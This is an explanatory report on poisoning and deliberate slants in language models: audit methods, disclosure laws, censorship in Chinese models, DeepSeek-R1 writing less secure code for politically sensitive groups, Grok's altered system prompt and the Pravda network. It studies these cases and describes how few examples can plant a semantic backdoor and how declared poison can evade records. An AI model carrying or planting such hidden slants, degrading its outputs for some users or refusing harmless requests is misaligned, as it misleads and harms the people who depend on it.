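In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a language model with 1.6 billion weights that it calls fully auditable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation and every piece of training data, so that ordinary computers of different kinds can replay any step and get identical results. They published the full pre-training dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Few people could replay the whole run, so the team wants many volunteers to check separate steps. A secret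 addition could still go undetected if nobody replayed the step that contained it.

Most companies would not publish their training data and weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can establish a claim mathematically without revealing either. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model this way because it would take too much computation. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes of computing to prove one training step for a modest image classifier. Their own method proves only how a model scores on texts that an auditor chooses after the builder has committed to the weights. This prevents the builder from swapping in a clean model for the test, but the method has the same limits as any other test that queries a model.

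### Recognising poison in an accurate record

If a record proves exactly which text a builder used, a dishonest builder can no longer poison the model with undeclared data. But the builder can declare the poisoned data truthfully, so that the proof still succeeds, and rely on nobody recognising it as poisoned.

How well this works depends on the data. An investigator who sorted Min and colleagues' fine-tuning set by subject would quickly notice that every answer about one public figure was negative. A slant would be much harder to see in pre-training text, where slanted articles about heat pumps would be mixed with thousands of sincere complaints. An article that mentions a boiler's invented safety award looks like any other product news. Even if the investigator found a lopsided collection of articles, it wouldn't show that anyone had intended the slant, and neither would a slant in the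 model's answers.

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model's answers come from training on an authorised dataset while keeping the data secret. Because users couldn't inspect the data themselves, they would depend entirely on whoever authorised the dataset to have searched it for poison.

When the poison comes from a data contributor, an honest builder can have an accurate record that includes the poisoned page. Once someone notices the falsehood, a builder who followed OWASP's advice to track where data came from and how it changed could use the record to trace the claim to its source, look for other text from there and identify which models had trained on it.

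### What builders have to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required builders of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Builders of models already on the market have until August 2027. On the European Commission's template, builders name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Builders also have to state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models.

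The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It doesn't list individual documents and is far too general to reveal a planted slant. A contributor's small website would probably fall outside the top 10%, and a general description wouldn't single out a hundred slanted answers written by the builder's own staff. A summary could still show that a builder had taken a lot of text from a known propaganda site.

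California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires only a high-level summary of the training datasets, which can give their size in general ranges. Donaghy and colleagues note that companies releasing open-weight models disclose their data to varying degrees, while projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish both the data and the training recipe.

Neither law requires a cryptographic link between the summary and the weights. A builder who left out a dataset would break the law, but a reader with only the summary and the model could not reliably detect the omission.

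## What has been observed in released models

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of secret poisoning in a language model in real use. Investigators would have to show that the behaviour comes from the weights or training data, and that someone put it there on purpose and hid it. Political censorship in Chinese models comes closest. Researchers have traced it to the weights of one model, and Chinese law gives developers an obvious reason for it, but the censorship is widely known.

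### Political answers from Chinese models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

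The evidence that Chinese models give false answers is weaker. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the main facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's answers failed this test about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's failed it only 8% of the time, which is within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer was false, but it could be an ordinary hallucination.

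The US government reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates were lower than that ratio may suggest, with DeepSeek V3.1 agreeing with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The US government also had an interest in the result, since its commerce secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

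NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also found a large difference between languages. Answers from this model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST had expanded its set of questions since testing DeepSeek V3.1, so the two models' figures are not comparable.

Most such studies use questions about China itself. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Claude scored how far each answer strayed from the country in question. The table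 gives the percentage of answers on the ten most affected topics in which material about China replaced much or all of the response.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14 | About 14 |

The behaviour depended on the topic, such as political opposition or human rights, not on whether the country was friendly to China. Questions about food and geography got normal answers unless they were about Taiwan. This pattern fits Min and colleagues' formal definition of a semantic backdoor.

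However, the experiment can't show that the cause was in the weights. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies that may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of the models. This might help explain why Kimi K2.5 did so badly in English when NIST had found its predecessor relatively uncensored in English, although the questions and scoring also differed. CEIAS tested each question only once per language and acknowledges that the models might behave differently if run directly.

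### What Chinese law requires

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values." They also prohibit content that endangers national security or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Pan and Xu cite reports that the regulator audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

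According to CEIAS, the approval test requires a provider to submit 2,000 questions covering political and other risks. For at least 90% of them, the model must either refuse or answer within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass even if it refused many reasonable questions on related subjects. CEIAS suggests that this explains why censorship meant for questions about China affects answers about Estonia or Australia.

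The law gives developers a motive, but a motive doesn't prove that the law caused the answers. Chinese censorship has removed a great deal from the web, so a model could learn the official view, or fail to learn about a protest, from text that its developer never slanted. If censored text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than who made the model. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

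Pan and Xu also compared answers on 30 less sensitive topics, which Chinese authorities allow people to discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there, which counts against a general difference in ability or commercial aims as the explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins could also explain its greater openness. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

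Refusals also have causes unrelated to politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted some answers as refusals because the model responded that it had no information about the political figure in the question. In the same study, Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, although neither comes from a Chinese company.

### Tracing the censorship to the weights

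A company can also block answers with software that runs outside the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara sent 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own API. For some of them, the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such a filter affects only DeepSeek's own service, so people who run the downloaded weights elsewhere don't encounter it.

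In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that much of R1's censorship remains when people run the model privately. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it gave censored answers to all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it usually skipped the reasoning and recited the official position. Occasionally it refused to answer.

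Comparisons with related models suggest that DeepSeek probably strengthened the censorship during R1's later training. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three Western models would answer. V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1, censored 13% of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs censored at most 0.3%. The test was bound to make R1 look worst because the researchers had selected prompts that it censored, but the difference between R1 and V3 is still too large for their shared pre-training text to explain easily. The missing reasoning also looks like a trained response to certain topics.

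This may not have required much data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 other training examples, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, but it also began to censor other subjects related to China. Yan and colleagues and Min and colleagues similarly planted slants with a few dozen to a hundred examples.

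R1's censorship is therefore in the weights, and it is very probably deliberate. Whether it counts as poisoning depends on how well hidden it is. The legal duty is public, and anyone who asks about Tiananmen Square can see the censorship, so R1 hardly appears normal on that subject. But a user who asks a less obviously sensitive question may not realise that the answer is censored. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near the wall praise Mao Zedong.

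### Attempts to retrain the slant away

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship through further training. It identified about 300 censored topics, trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and released the new version as R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues gave this version their roughly 10,000 prompts, it produced none of the refusals or stock answers they had found in R1. This suggests that training on the topics that trigger a semantic backdoor can remove it, though Perplexity could identify those topics only because the censorship was conspicuous.

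The retrained model, R1-1776, didn't always give better answers. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the prompts fully. When they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 choose the more accurate answer in each pair, it chose R1's 58% of the time. In one case, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, and GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. A model's preference is imperfect evidence of accuracy, but this result suggests that R1's weights still held much of the information that censorship kept out of its answers.

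Other developers seem to have had less success than Perplexity. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the models' political guidance. The two findings may be compatible, because the agency defines guidance more broadly, as the shaping of public opinion through content, whereas Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers. A model could stop refusing and still present facts selectively in favour of the official view.

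R1-1776 is a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity altered to change its political answers and then redistributed. Perplexity announced the change and its reasons, so this isn't poisoning, but users still have to trust Perplexity's judgement of which answers are unbiased.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) described an effect that users would find much harder to notice. The security company tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying only what the system prompt said about whom the code was for. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of R1's programs when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned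 in China.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is an absolute increase of 8.2 percentage points. The company collected 250 programs for each of 121 versions of the system prompt. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, the increase is about 2.2 standard errors, and one or two of the other 120 versions would show an increase that large by chance. The Tibet result is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the increases would be unlikely to fall by chance on the groups that the Chinese government considers most sensitive.

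Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. If its errors were equally common for all prompts, they would tend to hide a difference between prompts. They could create a difference only if the judge treated code differently when the code mentioned, for example, Uyghurs.

CrowdStrike ran the original weights directly, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have caused the effect. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was only a refusal.

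The finding resembles Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding model that plants flaws in American software. But CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training possibly gave the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these associations also affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike reports no explanation from DeepSeek.

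One result fits this explanation poorly. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, often showed even stronger effects on code. Naseh and colleagues found that the same model censored only 0.15% of their prompts. It could have picked up negative associations without learning to refuse, but the insecure code can't simply be a side effect of censored answers. Repeating the programming test on R1-1776 would show whether the effect remained after Perplexity trained the censorship away.

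### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users of the social network X. Users noticed within hours because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions.

xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok account on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change had broken its internal rules. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the chatbot around the clock, but did not name the person responsible.

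If this account is right, someone deliberately altered Grok but did not poison its weights. The evidence is mainly xAI's own statement, because outsiders could not inspect the running system. The timing also supports the account: the remarks started suddenly and stopped the same day, and a company can replace a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a large model usually takes much longer. However, a company could also quickly restore an earlier set of weights.

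The incident shows that an insider can change what a chatbot says to the public without the training that the poisoning experiments required. The instruction was crude, and it worked badly because the remarks also appeared in answers to unrelated questions. They would have attracted much less attention if they had appeared only in answers about South Africa.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that many researchers suspect are written more for web crawlers and chatbots than for people. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’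 Chatbots with Propaganda*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of cases, refuted it in 48% and did not respond in 18%.

These figures don't show that the network had poisoned any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and NewsGuard itself describes the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. All 34 came from prompts about narrow claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered, and none from prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these pages mainly because of "data voids",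 subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources.

It is hard to say why the two audits differ so much. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or how it classified the answers, and for including in its count some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, and the rate at which chatbots supported false claims varied, with Gemini doing so in 13.5% of its answers.

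Their citation test also provides little evidence about training data. A model that had learned a false claim during training could repeat it without citing any page, so an absence of Pravda links wouldn't rule out poisoning. A data void doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign either, because a falsehood that no other text contradicts should be the easiest kind to implant. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but point out that the Pravda sites mostly republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject.

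For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many model builders use as training data. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on an obscure claim could be far higher.

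A page in Common Crawl's archive may be filtered out before training or may have no effect on the model. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, for memorised propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from its site.

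A campaign can also fail for technical reasons. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its websites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without their articles.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT test shows that state propaganda reached a released model's weights, but not that the model would present the claim as true when asked about it, since a model can memorise an article and still answer from better sources. RT may have written the article only for human readers. Most of the Pravda network's pages appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, so the test could not show whether the network had influenced a model.

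### Altered models on public sites

The known examples of poisoned models on sites such as Hugging Face are mostly demonstrations, like PoisonGPT. The "semantic backdoors" that Min and colleagues reported in unaltered public models may well have arisen without deliberate poisoning.

Attackers have also uploaded models intended to cause harm. The uploads that security companies have reported generally contain files with hidden malicious code that runs when a user opens them. This code can give an attacker control of the user's computer, but it doesn't implant a false fact or a slant in the model. A scanner can look for it without prompting the model.

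No attack like PoisonGPT has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because users would probably mistake a single altered fact for a hallucination.
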